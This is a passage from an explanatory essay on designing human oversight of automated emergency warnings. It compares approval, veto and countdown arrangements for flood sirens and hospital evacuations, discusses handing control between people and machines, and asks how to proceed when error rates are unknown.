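The formula fits scarce treatment badly because there may be no false alarm when both patients need the ventilator and only one can have it. Doctors can use r and w to measure how often they correct factual errors, such as a test result in the wrong patient's record, but not to determine how much priority to give the younger patient. A doctor who changes the ranking because she objects to the agreed values isn't correcting an error.

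### Act unless someone objects

Requiring approval and allowing a veto give the same officer the same chance to judge an alarm. They differ when she doesn't answer.

Suppose 40% of a flood siren's alarms are real. A needless siren does 2 units of harm because some people will drive away in the dark. A flood without a warning does 20, and a five-minute delay does 0.5. When the officer answers, she cancels 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. The table shows the expected harm for each alarm.

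| Arrangement | She always answers | She answers 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siren sounds at once | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Siren sounds unless she vetoes it | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Siren waits for her approval | 0.83 | 2.26 |

If she always answers, approval and veto work equally well, and both are better than sounding the siren at once. If she misses one call in five, approval becomes the worst of the three. She would have to answer about 95% of the time for approval to be better than sounding the siren at once. An office with one employee probably can't guarantee that every night of the year.

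A countdown is a poor choice when acting by default could kill people. If nobody answers at a hospital, the software should call the next manager on the list rather than put patients on buses. A veto also doesn't protect against an official who is present but reluctant to warn people, as the delays in Valencia showed. A town could require the official to record a reason for stopping the siren, or make the system raise the alarm again if the water keeps rising.

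### Ask a person when the machine is unsure

The machine could also decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a person. The formula gives the cutoffs. With the hospital's values, and if the reviewer is equally good at every level of risk, it is best to ignore alarms with less than about a 5% chance of being real, have a person review those between 5% and 73%, and act at once on those above 73%. Below 5%, so few alarms are real that the needless evacuations the reviewer would approve do more harm than ignoring every alarm. Above 73%, she would prevent too few needless evacuations to make up for the necessary ones she would delay or cancel.

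This works only if the machine's 73% really means 73%. An overconfident model fails exactly when it should ask for help.

The reviewer is also unlikely to be equally good at every case. Cases with uncertain machine predictions may be hard for her too, so a service should measure r and w on those cases instead of using her overall record. Giving her only the strange cases would cause the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

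A disaster can also produce more uncertain cases than people can review. On an ordinary night, dispatch software might receive 50 calls an hour and pass the five uncertain ones to a person. During a flood, it might receive 400 calls an hour and pass 200 uncertain ones to two dispatchers. The service then needs a rule for the cases they can't get to. It could reasonably send help in order of the software's risk estimates, but then the machine would be making decisions it was supposed to leave to people.

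### Automate what can be undone

Another approach is to automate the early steps that do little harm and leave the final one to a person. For example, a hospital's system can automatically call in staff and bring ambulances closer. The staff go home if the forecast improves, and if it gets worse, the managers have gained an hour to decide who can travel.

In the formula, this lowers F for the automatic step and D for the later decision, but neither falls to zero. An ambulance waiting at the hospital isn't available for other patients, and staff who have been called in for nothing five times may be slower the sixth time. Some actions look reversible but aren't. An official can cancel a siren, but by then people may already have driven onto a flooded road.

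Software can also complete a decision that a person has already made. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. After a warning that they were about to hit the ground, the pilots immediately tried to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki thinks an automatic mechanism to retract the brakes could have prevented the crash. It makes almost no sense to apply full power and the speed brakes together, so the machine could infer what the pilots wanted.

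Emergency services have similar gaps between a decision and its execution. Once an official has ordered a district to evacuate, software could send the phone alert, open the shelter and tell the bus company without separate approvals. It should check for contradictions first, such as an evacuation route that the police have closed.

### Changing who decides during an emergency

The human and the machine don't have to keep the same roles as an emergency develops. Inagaki argues that designers should ask who does what and when. Airline pilots usually steer by hand during takeoff and often hand navigation over to the autopilot while cruising. Either arrangement could be a bad choice for the entire flight.

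A town might let its emergency manager decide how to respond to a hurricane while there are days to spare, then let a gauge trigger the siren once the water is an hour away. Control could also pass to the machine when the manager has been awake for 30 hours or has 20 decisions waiting. Inagaki calls such a change adaptive automation if set criteria, such as workload or performance, determine it.

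Either the human or the machine still has to decide when control passes between them. The machine may take control from a person who has good reason to keep it, but a person may be too busy or tired to notice that she needs help. Inagaki recommends using mathematical models, simulations and experiments to work this out, and doesn't think a general principle about human authority can settle it.

A change of control can also leave nobody in charge. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as being in control. A duty officer could assume that the siren will sound by itself while the system waits for her approval. A large message showing who has control would help, and so would transferring control only at a few points that everyone has rehearsed.

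### When nobody knows the numbers

The most serious objection to the formula is that services seldom know p, r or w. Alarms for dam failures are too rare to estimate p reliably, and few offices record which alarms people cancelled and what happened next. Inagaki quotes Sheridan making a similar complaint about lists of what people and machines do best, which is that designers need data from the particular context and mostly don't have any. Invented numbers could make a guess look scientific, or help an official defend a choice she had already made.

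But some decisions don't require precise numbers. No plausible value of r would justify holding an earthquake alert until the shaking had passed. The hospital mainly needs to know whether w could be as high as 45%, and even a small test provides some evidence. If reviewers wrongly cancelled none of the real emergencies in 20 realistic drills, w could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% limit. At 14%, a review would be worthwhile even if the reviewer stopped only 30% of false alarms. People may perform better in drills than they would at three in the morning, so the margin needs to be generous.

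When plausible values give different answers, the calculation can't settle who should decide, but it does show what to find out next. If the answer depends mainly on D, the service should measure how long a review takes and how many people could have moved in that time. If it depends on F, more drills won't help, and the council needs to ask residents how bad a needless evacuation would be.

Research doesn't yet provide clear answers. SAPEA found a good deal of work on human control of weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but no evidence yet on how much control is adequate for different uses in crisis management. It also reports that developers of crisis tools don't consistently put a human in the loop or test that arrangement under stress. The two ambulance trials don't fill this gap, because neither let the software act alone or compared a countdown with required approval.

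An emergency office could run such a comparison without risking lives. It could replay forecasts from past storms and randomly assign duty officers to approve each siren, veto it during a countdown, or watch the software act. Researchers would record every wrong decision and how long it took. They would need to include many nights when the river didn't flood, and some calls at three in the morning.
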